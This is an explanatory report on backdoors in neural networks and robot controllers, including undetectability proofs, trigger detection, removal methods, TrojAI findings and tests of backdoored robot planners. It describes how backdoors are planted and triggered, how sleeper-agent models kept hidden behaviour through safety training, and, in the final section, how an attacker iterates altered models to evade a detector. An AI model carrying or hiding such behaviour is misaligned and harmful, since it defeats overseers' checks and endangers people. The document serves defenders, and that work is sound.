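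An attacker who needs only the ten robots guarding a parliament has a much better chance of escaping notice. The army can make this harder by randomly assigning robots to sensitive posts after delivery and inspecting a larger share of those robots. Inspectors have to choose the sample themselves, because a supplier who knew which robots they would open could tamper only with the others. They also have to keep sampling while the robots are in service, since a repair crew could install a doctored chip after the first inspection.

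If the flaw is in the design or software that all the robots share, all 300 sampled robots will match the approved files, and inspectors will learn no more about the flaw from 300 robots than from one. They might still recognise something suspicious in that one robot. Cutting open a single pager battery could have exposed the plot against Hezbollah, because no battery should contain an explosive. A trojan in the approved design would be much harder to recognise because it is made of the same kinds of cells as the rest of the chip, and a backdoor in the weights would be harder still.

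## Whether a backdoor in a neural network can be made undetectable

A backdoor in a neural network consists of weights, like the rest of the network, so inspectors have no foreign part to look for. Better tools may find backdoors that today's tools miss, but cryptographers have proved that in some networks an attacker can hide a backdoor from every test that anyone could practically run. These proofs assume that certain calculations are too hard to carry out, and much of computer security relies on similar assumptions. Other proofs favour the defender, and most of them show how to protect the robot without first determining whether its model has a backdoor.

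### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) states the question precisely. In the paper's setting, a customer pays an outside company to train a model. A dishonest company can replace the agreed training procedure with one that produces both a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly to make the model give a different answer. In a robot, the key holder might be able to make the model classify an unarmed person as armed. Inspectors have no single trigger to find, because the key holder can make a new one for each situation.

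An inspector receives a finished model and has to decide which procedure produced it. Let T be a test that outputs 1 when it raises the alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T(altered model) = 1] − Pr[T(clean model) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

The left side is the test's advantage. A test that raises the alarm on 30 per cent of altered models and 30 per cent of clean ones has no advantage, because an alarm gives no indication of whether a model was altered. The security parameter n is comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and the attacker can increase it. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The term negl(n) is a negligible quantity, one that eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n.

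Black-box undetectability means that a test can't detect the backdoor if it can only run the model and see its outputs. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) defines white-box undetectability using a test that also receives the training data and every weight. White-box undetectability is harder to achieve, because a tester who has the weights can inspect them as well as run the model.

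An altered model that meets either definition must be about as accurate as a clean one, since a drop in accuracy would reveal the backdoor. The buyer also learns almost nothing when a model passes inspection. Suppose an army thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its supplier planted an undetectable backdoor. Clean and altered models are almost equally likely to pass, so after a pass the chance is still about 5 per cent. Only evidence from outside the model, such as training records or an employee's testimony, could change that estimate.

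### Triggers that only the key holder can make

The black-box result applies to any model and uses digital signatures, the same tool that lets a robot check who sent an order. The altered model gives the same answers as the original unless its input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. An inspector who could efficiently find even one input on which the two models differ could therefore also efficiently forge signatures without the key. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of cryptography depends on it.

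Reading the weights does not help an inspector find the trigger if the backdoor checks for a digital signature. The model needs only the public key, which can verify a signature but cannot make one. By contrast, someone who reads a program that checks for a fixed password may find the password. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that even a tester who has all the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

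A tester who can inspect the network's internals might notice that it contains a signature check, because the construction does not hide it, so the guarantee covers only black-box access. An army could reasonably reject a target-recognition model that contains a signature check, even if nobody without the signing key can trigger the backdoor.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means seeing some triggers does not help anyone make new ones. If an army recorded a trigger during an attack, it could replay the recording to check other robots for the same backdoor, but it could not predict the next trigger.

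An army might train the model further on its own data, hoping to erase any backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this can fail completely, because any neural network has a version, one layer deeper and of similar size, that gives the same outputs and that standard further training does not change. An inspector would probably be suspicious if training had no effect, so it is still worth trying as a test.

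### When the inspector can read the weights

The white-box result of 2022 covers a much narrower class of models. One type uses random Fourier features, a method that sets the first layer of a network at random and trains only the output layer. The second type is a similar network with one hidden layer of random weights. In both cases the dishonest company runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the backdoor in the Fourier models would mean solving problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. The proof for the second type relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

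Anyone who sees one triggered input can learn to trigger this backdoor on any other input, a weakness the signature version avoids. That would matter to a criminal selling loan approvals, but much less to coup organisers who need the override for one night. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also leave open whether this backdoor can survive further training.

The 2022 proof relies on knowing the distribution of clean random weights. Training normally adjusts all of the many layers in a robot's vision model, and nobody has a comparable mathematical description of the resulting weights, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) acknowledges. That paper's backdoor for modern networks defeated defences that examine the weights, but the paper does not fully prove that the backdoor is white-box undetectable.

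*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to deeper networks. It studies a statistical form of white-box undetectability, which does not depend on limits to the tester's computing power. An army should therefore not assume that a model is safe from provably undetectable backdoors just because it has many layers. These theorems do not cover how often inspectors find cruder backdoors, but researchers have measured this in experiments.

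### Networks that nobody can read

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, prove a white-box result that covers any training method, if the company obfuscates the network before delivering it. Obfuscation rewrites a program to be extremely hard to understand without changing its behavior. Their backdoor is also non-replicable. They extend the approach to language models, drawing on steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text.

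The proof needs one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong kind of obfuscation. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient tester can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have candidate methods based on well-studied assumptions, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes the obfuscation as still impractical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

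The theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated network with a clean obfuscated network. A company might have honest reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets or private information in the training data. But an army can insist on an unobfuscated network, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Full cryptographic obfuscation would probably be easy to notice because it takes so much computation. Lighter, improvised methods might be harder to recognise, and Kalavasis and colleagues suggest studying whether they could make the attack practical.

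### What defenders can do besides detecting

An army may be able to protect itself without knowing whether a model has a backdoor.

| Task | Question | What the army gains |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a backdoor | Does this model contain one? | It can reject the model |
| Catching a trigger | Is the input that has just arrived a trigger? | It can stop the robot from acting on that input |
| Removing a backdoor | Can we get safe answers from this model, whether or not it has one? | It can use the model without settling the question |
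| Reconstructing the rule | Which inputs count as triggers? | It can block triggers that nobody has used yet |

Detecting a backdoor, removing it and finding its trigger are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. An army could remove a backdoor without ever learning that it had been there, or know that a model has a backdoor without knowing what triggers it.

### Catching a trigger as it arrives

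Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who examines each input at the moment the model receives it. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f from a known class, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
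4. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, each with a 50 per cent chance, and has to say which.

The answer depends on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs to which those functions can assign every possible combination of yes and no. If the VC dimension is d, the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is

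max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender's confidence approaches certainty exactly when ε = o(1/d), meaning that ε shrinks faster than 1/d. With a VC dimension of a million, the attacker's changes would have to affect far fewer than one ordinary input in a million.

The defender can make use of the rarity of triggers, even though it makes them hard to find by random testing. The defender trains fresh models on small random samples of the suspect model's own answers. If the attacker changed the answers on at most a fraction ε of inputs, a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including any of them. The fresh models then vote on a suspicious input, and if most of them disagree with the suspect model, the defender treats the input as a trigger.

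The method in this proof takes exponential time, which rules it out for large models. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class that has an efficient learning algorithm. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender can sometimes do even better. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to run the tree once and check whether it took unusually many questions to reach an answer.

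If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence against backdoors works for every circuit of reasonable size. Against the worst-case attacker, an efficient defender does hardly better than guessing. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can protect all neural networks. The four researchers think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the obfuscated function used in their proof, but a hostile supplier could use other methods.

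The game is also easier for defenders than a real attack because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, as the organisers of a coup would, the clean and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell them apart. Christiano and colleagues suggest giving the defender more information about how the function was made. In their worst case, a defender with the original secret key used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger.

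### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing one's hands without first testing them for germs. The method relies on a pattern in the correct answers, which the attacker does not control.

Suppose a model predicts how much battery charge a robot uses per kilometre, and the true figure rises in a straight line with load. A backdoor makes the model give a false answer at 40 kilograms. The army can ask the model about 20 and 30 kilograms instead. If the answers are 5 and 6 units, extending the straight line gives 7 units at 40 kilograms.

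The attacker may have altered one of those answers too, so the army repeats the calculation with many random pairs of loads and takes the median. It must choose the pairs so that each load, considered alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted range. If the model is badly wrong on 1 per cent of loads, no more than about 2 per cent of the pairs will contain a bad answer, and those will barely affect the median.

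Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works for functions close to linear, with any number of input variables, and for functions close to polynomials of low degree. A different technique produces an entire clean model for what they call Fourier-heavy functions, which include shallow decision trees and functions of only a few yes-or-no inputs. In each case, if the suspect model is accurate on average, the army ends up with essentially the same answers whatever the attacker did. The army can check that accuracy with a modest number of random examples.

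The method also magnifies small errors. In the basic version for linear functions, the model must be about 20n times as accurate as the answers the army wants, where n is the number of input variables. That is 2,000 times for 100 variables and 20 million times for an image with a million pixels. A more elaborate version lowers this multiple if the noise in the true data is harmless.

These theorems are a poor fit for target recognition. Nobody has shown that the correct answer to "is this person armed?" is close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the pixels. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over the range of possibilities, but camera images are not, since nearly all random arrangements of pixels look like static. No single method can work for every task, because when the correct answers have no pattern, cleaning a suspect model takes about as much data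 as training a new one. For now, the technique might protect a simple calculation inside a robot, but not the system that selects whom to shoot.

Another way to weaken triggers is to make several copies of an input, add different random noise to each, and average the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this can cancel the effect of small changes without anyone having to detect them. But an attacker who knows how much noise the army uses can prepare a larger change, and adding more noise worsens the model's answers to inputs without a trigger.

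### Reconstructing the rule behind the triggers

Some attackers can reach a model only through its training data. A contractor who labels photographs, for example, might mislabel those that meet a secret condition. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a backdoor's secret condition is easy to install through false labels alone, it is not too hard for a defender to learn.

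Suppose the attacker labels examples according to a secret rule, and training on them produces a model that releases the payload on most new triggers and on few other inputs. The training run has learned the rule from the examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the run and get a model that follows the rule about as accurately. Kaneko's main lemma is that the attacker's training run cannot learn a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples. A secret key does not help the attacker if the model is self-contained, because the defender can read any key supplied with the input, and any other key can influence the weights only through the labels.

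Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (mostly weights). In each test, an attacker trained a model to give a fixed response to triggers, and a defender trained the same base model to detect triggers, a task on which guessing would score 50 per cent. The attacker and defender had the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers.

| Rule for triggers | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
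|---|---|---|
| One number in a secret position of a list is large | 86–94 per cent | 85–93 per cent |
| A secret weighted sum of the whole list falls in a certain range | 50–51 per cent | 48–51 per cent |
| The text has a particular sentence structure | 86 per cent | 84 per cent |
| The text has a particular writing style | 79 per cent | 80 per cent |
| The text contains a statistical pattern of words | 90 per cent | 88 per cent |

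The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the others give averages. With the weighted sum, the attacker's models scored 82 to 87 per cent on the examples they had trained on but no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. The lists had only 16 numbers, so the result shows that the usual training method failed but doesn't rule out that another method could work.

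These results favour defenders only if the defenders have labelled examples of triggers representative of the attacker's. An inspector who examines a robot before deployment usually has none. Kaneko points out that examples can come from red-team exercises or investigations after an incident, but if the attackers plan to use an override only once, the first incident may be the coup. Kaneko also states that the results concern only reconstruction, not detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour.

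In one experiment, the defender obtained examples from the backdoored model itself using trigger inversion, which searches backwards from a model's behaviour for an input that sets off a backdoor. The trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear in the text. With one or two phrases, the examples found this way worked as well as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search looked for inputs that produced the exact response the attacker had chosen, but someone inspecting a robot might not know that response and would then have to guess it first.

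### What a buyer should ask about training

The most worrying theorems apply to an attacker who controls the training run or writes the weights directly. A contractor who can only mislabel photographs has much less power than the company that trains the model. An army therefore needs to know who could have influenced the training, and how, before it decides how much to trust an inspection of the weights.

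Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers used in training, or that several organisations generate them together. In a simple version of the joint method, each organisation picks a secret random number and publishes a hash of it. They then all reveal their numbers and combine them. The hashes prevent anyone from changing a number after seeing the others, so the result is random as long as at least one organisation is honest and all of them reveal their numbers.

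The army also needs evidence that the company used those random numbers, the agreed data and the agreed procedure. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove this, but producing the proof takes much more computation than the training. If the model is small and the procedure gives the same result every time, it might be cheaper for the army to repeat the training on its own computers and compare the weights.

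With these checks in place, a dishonest supplier would have to plant a backdoor mainly through the training data. If it used only false labels, Kaneko's lemma would apply. But the lemma does not cover training inputs that an attacker has designed around a secret key, so inspectors would have to examine the data too.

Proof that a company followed a training procedure is most useful when the army chose the procedure and needed only the company's computers. If the army also needs the company's expertise, it may let the company choose the network, data and training method, and the proof would not show that those choices were honest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave this harder case open. The army would need its own specialists to review the plan before training begins. Inspecting the company's random numbers later would not replace that review, because in the white-box attack of 2022 the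 tampered numbers pass every efficient test for randomness.

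## How well planted triggers are found in trained models and robots

The proofs about undetectable backdoors concern what an attacker could do in principle, but an army also needs to know how often existing detectors catch the backdoors that people already know how to plant. Researchers measure this by planting backdoors in some models, leaving others clean, and checking whether a detector can tell them apart. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, did this for several years in its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), identifies two main ways to find a backdoor in a finished model: weight analysis, which looks for traces in the weights, and trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets the backdoor off.

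### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and the changes may leave a statistical pattern. Inspectors need white-box access to look for it, but they don't have to run the model. A simple version works like this:

1. The inspectors collect a reference set, perhaps 100 clean models and 100 backdoored ones, all built like the suspect model.
2. They reduce each model to a list of numbers z₁, z₂, … zₖ, such as the average and the largest weight in each layer.
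3. They fit a formula that separates the two groups. The simplest is a weighted sum, s = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₖzₖ, with the a's set so that backdoored models tend to score high.
4. They pick a threshold that only a few clean models exceed, say 5 per cent of them.
5. They calculate s for the suspect model. A score above the threshold is an alarm.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes an approach of this kind, which needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the model's outputs.

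Once the formula exists, checking another model is quick, but building the reference set is expensive. To check a supplier's controller this way, an army might have to train hundreds of similar controllers, and it would need something close to the supplier's data and methods. Its inspectors would also have to plant the example backdoors, so the formula might miss a kind of backdoor they had not thought of.

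### Trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse, an early inversion method from 2019, looks for backdoors in models that sort images into classes. Suppose a robot's model has ten classes, one of them "friendly vehicle". The inspectors take some ordinary pictures and ask how small a patch would make the model put all of them in that class. A patch has a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Adding it to a picture x gives

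x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

A computer then adjusts m and Δ a little at a time to minimise

(the model's average error in answering "friendly vehicle") + λ × (the size of m)

where λ controls how much a small patch matters. The inspectors repeat the search for the other nine classes and compare the results. In a clean model, all ten patches should be fairly large, because it takes a lot of paint to make a tank, a tree and a dog all look like a friendly vehicle. In a backdoored model, the attacker has already created a shortcut to one class, and the search tends to find it.

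Suppose the median patch covers 100 pixels and the median distance from that figure is 10 pixels, but the patch for "friendly vehicle" covers only 9. Its score is

(100 − 9) / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 6.1

The constant makes the score roughly comparable to a number of standard deviations. Neural Cleanse treats anything above 2 as an alarm.

When inversion raises an alarm, it also produces a suspected trigger patch, which inspectors can test by printing it and holding it in front of the robot. Weight analysis gives them only a score. But the search is designed for triggers that are small, fixed patterns and for models with a short list of possible answers. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors triggered by an ordinary feature of the scene, such as a red car, which a search for small patches could easily miss.

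Language models make the search much harder. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that the vocabulary of such a model often exceeds 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At that size, a five-token trigger has more than 3 × 10²² possible values. The computer can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether that helps, but it can only change a token by replacing it with another. The inspectors may also have to guess the payload, since a language model can produce any text.

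### What TrojAI found

TrojAI began work in 2020, and its rounds grew steadily harder. The first used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection and malware, then reinforcement learning in July 2023, network traffic in February 2024 and large language models in April 2024. In each round, teams from universities and companies built detectors and practised on a public set of clean and backdoored models. The standards agency NIST then tested the detectors on other models it had kept secret.

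The teams never saw the secret models. They sent their detectors to NIST as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them on machines with no network access. This kept people from studying the models by hand, because the programme wanted to know what automatic tools could do. NIST also ran the detectors on the public models to find out how much each one had merely adapted to its practice set.

Weight analysis worked best on small models for which the teams had reference sets. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weights. Trigger inversion took far more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially on larger models. Even so, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. They conclude that the traditional methods don't work on these models because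 there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the course of a conversation.

Detection techniques that worked in one domain often did not carry over to another, such as from images to text, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work. This matters for robots because their models may combine camera images, spoken orders and movement. The reinforcement-learning rounds come closest to robot control, because such models learn by trial and error which actions bring a reward. A backdoor in one of these models could cause a series of movements that each look harmless, so inspectors may have no single wrong answer to search for. An army should therefore give little weight to a detector's score on image classifiers and ask for results on controllers like its own.

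The teams also found backdoor-like weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model whose training pictures nearly always show cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans and warn that attackers could exploit them like planted triggers. A robot might learn to link a certain colour of jacket with carrying a weapon. If an outsider discovers the link and the army does not, the outsider has a hidden override. Inspectors who find such a link cannot tell from the model alone whether the supplier was malicious or careless, but they have good reason to reject the model either way.

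Removing a backdoor also proved difficult. The programme's methods reduced the danger, but defenders could not be certain that a repaired model was clean. Reese and colleagues also review experiments on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. In some cases, training the models on examples meant to provoke it taught them to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised training method that improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

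### Scanners for language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, found a way to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in their experiments had memorised the examples that taught them the backdoor especially well. Their scanner uses this in three stages:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings to get varied outputs, some of which reproduce training examples with the trigger in them.
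2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary requests and measures how the model reacts. A fragment is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the request, if the answers become unusually predictable, and if they differ greatly from the normal ones.

The scanner produces a ranked list of likely triggers, which people can then test. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload (88 per cent) and none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

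The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger released the payload about half the time. Triggers in ordinary code are exact, so nothing happens if one digit of a 64-bit number is wrong. A trained trigger can be much less precise, so random testing has a better chance of finding it than of finding a coded one.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of its scanner, which needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other types of backdoor. Its developers have not tested it on models that also take images, as a robot's model probably would. The scanner also relies on the backdoor having come from training examples that the model memorized, and an attacker who edits the weights directly can plant a backdoor without any such examples.

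*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that does not need memorised examples. The researchers take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, because those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for the ones where the two models' internal activity differs most.

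They tried this with 518 groups of ten prompts on various topics, aiming to rank the groups related to the backdoor near the top, where an inspector would see them. The method scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on eight backdoored models, where 1 is a perfect top ten and a random order scores about 0.02 or less. One of these models responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, a trigger defined by meaning rather than a fixed phrase. When the researchers tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence of memorised examples.

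This is a promising result for inspectors who know neither the trigger nor the payload. But some of the prompts have to come reasonably close to the trigger. The researchers had added a few groups that did, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method also needs a suitable public model to start from, and there may not be one for a military controller.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues are more pessimistic. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, they argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its payload, meaning what the attacker wants it to do. Every language model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, it will switch to Spanish when a prompt asks it to, and a detector cannot distinguish this from an attack without information about the payload. Haselhorst and colleagues partly avoid the problem by giving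 a person a ranked list and letting them decide what looks malicious. Army inspectors are also in a better position than someone checking a general chatbot, because they can list many of the payloads they fear, such as firing on friendly troops or ignoring a lawful order to stop.

Knowing the payload may not be enough to find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and gave the defender full access and a description of the payload. Two methods that search for a prompt that produces the payload never recovered the planted trigger, but found other prompts that made the model misbehave. A third method, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusing harmful requests, recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time. Detecting that a model had been altered was easier, because many of the backdoored models had become generally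 easier to talk into harmful answers, though a careful attacker would try to avoid that side effect.

Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed a known payload and looked for triggers that depend on meaning, such as the model learning that the year is 2028. They found these triggers in simple demonstration models but not in more realistic settings. A coup plotter might well prefer such a trigger, because nobody has to send the robots a signal.

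It may be easier to catch the backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites monitors that detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper agents from the model's internal activity. Given one triggered input and one ordinary input chosen at random, such a monitor scores the triggered one higher more than 99 per cent of the time. These results come from controlled experiments, whereas an army would have to rely on the monitor at the moment of the attack.

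### Trigger words in robot planners

Some robots use a language model as a planner, which turns a request such as "make coffee" into a list of actions. In *MuTRAP*, a study from Binghamton University, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted trigger words in planners based on seven language models. When a request contained a trigger word, the plans included 97 to 100 per cent of the harmful steps the researchers had chosen. When a request had no trigger word, at least 99 per cent of the plans contained none of these steps.

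The backdoor did not make the planners worse at ordinary tasks. The researchers compared clean and altered versions of five models by running their plans for six household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator of home life. Each altered version completed slightly more tasks on average than its clean counterpart. An army that accepted planners based on their performance would have had no reason to reject the altered ones. The team also gave an altered planner control of a real robot arm on a wheeled base. When it was asked to serve an apple and the request contained a trigger word, it picked up a toy knife and cut a toy hand.

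In all these tests, the backdoor was in a small add-on that adapts the main language model to a particular robot's work. The main model itself was clean, so inspectors who examined only that model, or checked only its hash, would have missed the backdoor.

One experiment suggests that inspectors might expose a hidden payload by trial and error. In a small model with ten carelessly chosen triggers, unrelated words also released the payload, in up to 72 per cent of cases. With better-chosen triggers this fell to 2.5 per cent. Even at that rate, an inspector who tried 120 random words would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the payload at least once, if each word's chance were independent. Other models may be less prone to this. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that using several triggers would weaken scanners that look for one dominant pattern, including Microsoft's, but they did not run any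 detector on their altered planners and leave defences to future work.

### Triggers made of a robot's own movements

A trigger can come from the robot itself. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026), a study from Michigan Technological University, used a sequence of three movements that the robot had just made. The earlier robot studies it lists used triggers an inspector might spot, such as an odd word in an order, a grey bin on a road or a yellow CD in front of the camera.

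The researchers simulated three four-legged Unitree robots, the Go1, Go2 and A1, in the robotics simulator Gazebo. A language model had to steer each robot out of a room, and the payload was an emergency stop. Across three language models and three room layouts, the attack worked in 269 of 270 trials. In the other trial, the robot started so close to a door that it left before the attack began. Without the trigger, the robots got out in at least 80% of trials. The researchers wrote the trigger into the robot's record of past actions instead of waiting for it to occur naturally, so the trials measured how reliably the payload followed the trigger but not how practical the trigger would be in the field.

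The backdoor was in the written instructions that the model's provider gives it before each task, which the robot's owner couldn't see. Analyzing the model's weights would therefore not reveal it, but anyone allowed to read the instructions could find it in minutes. An army can deal with backdoors hidden there by requiring the supplier to hand over every instruction the model receives.

A similar trigger trained into the weights would be much harder to find. The robot in the study had six basic actions, which can form only 216 sequences of three, so inspectors who suspected a three-action trigger could test every sequence. Testing all of the about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ sequences of 20 actions would take a simulator 116 years at a million tests a second. Obidov and colleagues suggest watching for unusual sequences of movement while the robot works, or regularly clearing its memory of past actions so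 that a long trigger can't build up. They have not yet tested either defence.

*StepTrigger* (2026) concerns backdoors in legged robots whose models combine vision and language. The trigger is based on the robot's physical contact, roughly which of its feet are touching the ground. The paper warns that a backdoored planner could choose unsafe routes or cause collisions, yet still pass standard checks. Inspectors would therefore have to consider triggers that arrive through the robot's sense of its own body, as well as through its cameras, microphones and memory.

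### Checking plans before the robot acts

In *PROTEA*, some members of the Binghamton team (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) also present a defence that uses a second language model to judge each plan before the robot carries it out, without looking for the backdoor itself. To test it, they took 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviours, such as pouring detergent into a glass and then emptying the glass into a coffee maker. In the harder cases, they scattered the harmful steps among innocent ones.

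They compared three ways of judging. In the simplest, the judge reads the whole plan at once, along with a description of everything around the robot. In the second, the description leaves out objects that the plan does not involve. In the full PROTEA method, the judge also considers one action at a time and keeps a record of how the relevant objects have changed. The table compares the simplest method with the full one for three of the six judges.

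| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Alarms that were correct, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, step by step | Alarms that were correct, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 90% | 92% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86% | 96% | 86% | 75% |
| Grok-3-mini | 96% | 93% | 95% | 69% |

For these three judges, the more elaborate method mainly produced more false alarms, such as flagging a robot for walking towards a bin or switching on a second light. The elaborate method helped three other judges, which had caught only 51 to 79 per cent of harmful plans with the simplest one. Newer models would probably do better at either task.

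The researchers inserted the harmful plans in this test instead of using a backdoored planner, but that matters little to a judge that sees only the plan. A more important limitation is that the harm, such as putting detergent in coffee, was obvious once the judge had put the steps together. An armed robot's lawful plans may include shooting someone, and the plan for an unlawful shooting could contain the same steps. The judge would also need to know who gave the order, who the target is and whether the camera model has described that person correctly. Altaweel and colleagues assume that the judge is trustworthy, so an army could not simply use one from the company that supplied the planner.

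### What an alarm or a pass is worth

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of altered models and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of clean ones. An army tests 10,000 models, 100 of which are altered.

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are correct, because clean models are so much more common that even the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the altered ones. Of the 9,410 models that pass, 5 are altered, or about 1 in 1,900.

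The army can run a second detector on the 590 models that the first one flagged. If the second is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it will flag about 90 altered models and 25 clean ones, so nearly four in five of the remaining alarms will be correct. In practice the mistakes will often be related. For instance, a clean model with a natural trojan could set off any detector that works by inversion.

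An army that buys one controller for its whole fleet can read the same figures as probabilities. Let p be the chance, before testing, that the model is altered, c the share of altered models that the detector catches, and f the share of clean models that raise a false alarm. After a pass, the chance that the model is altered is

(1 − c)p / [(1 − c)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)]

With p at 1 per cent, this gives about 0.05 per cent. If the army has reason to distrust the supplier and puts p at 20 per cent, the chance after a pass is 1.3 per cent, which is a large risk for a controller that will run every robot in the force.

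Most of the published tests are too small to establish figures like 95 and 5 per cent. Microsoft's scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still get through 13 without an alarm about once in 18 attempts. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent, testers need to scan about 59 clean models without an alarm.

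False alarms are an even bigger problem for monitors that run while the robots work, because triggers are so rare. In a fleet with 5 million encounters a day, a monitor that wrongly flags one in every 10,000 will raise 500 false alarms a day, and the people who investigate them may not look closely at a real one.

### When the attacker can run the detector

This arithmetic assumes that the 95 per cent figure applies to the model being inspected. Testers measured it on models whose makers had not adjusted them to evade the detector. A supplier who has a copy of the detector can make many altered versions of a model, test them privately and deliver one that passes. If each version independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the supplier will need 20 attempts on average, and will have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one pass in 60 attempts.

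The detector catches almost none of this supplier's altered models, so c is close to zero. The chance that a passed model is altered is then about 1 in 95, up from 1 in 100 before the test. A pass is now very weak evidence that a model has been altered, because altered models almost always pass and unaltered ones sometimes fail.

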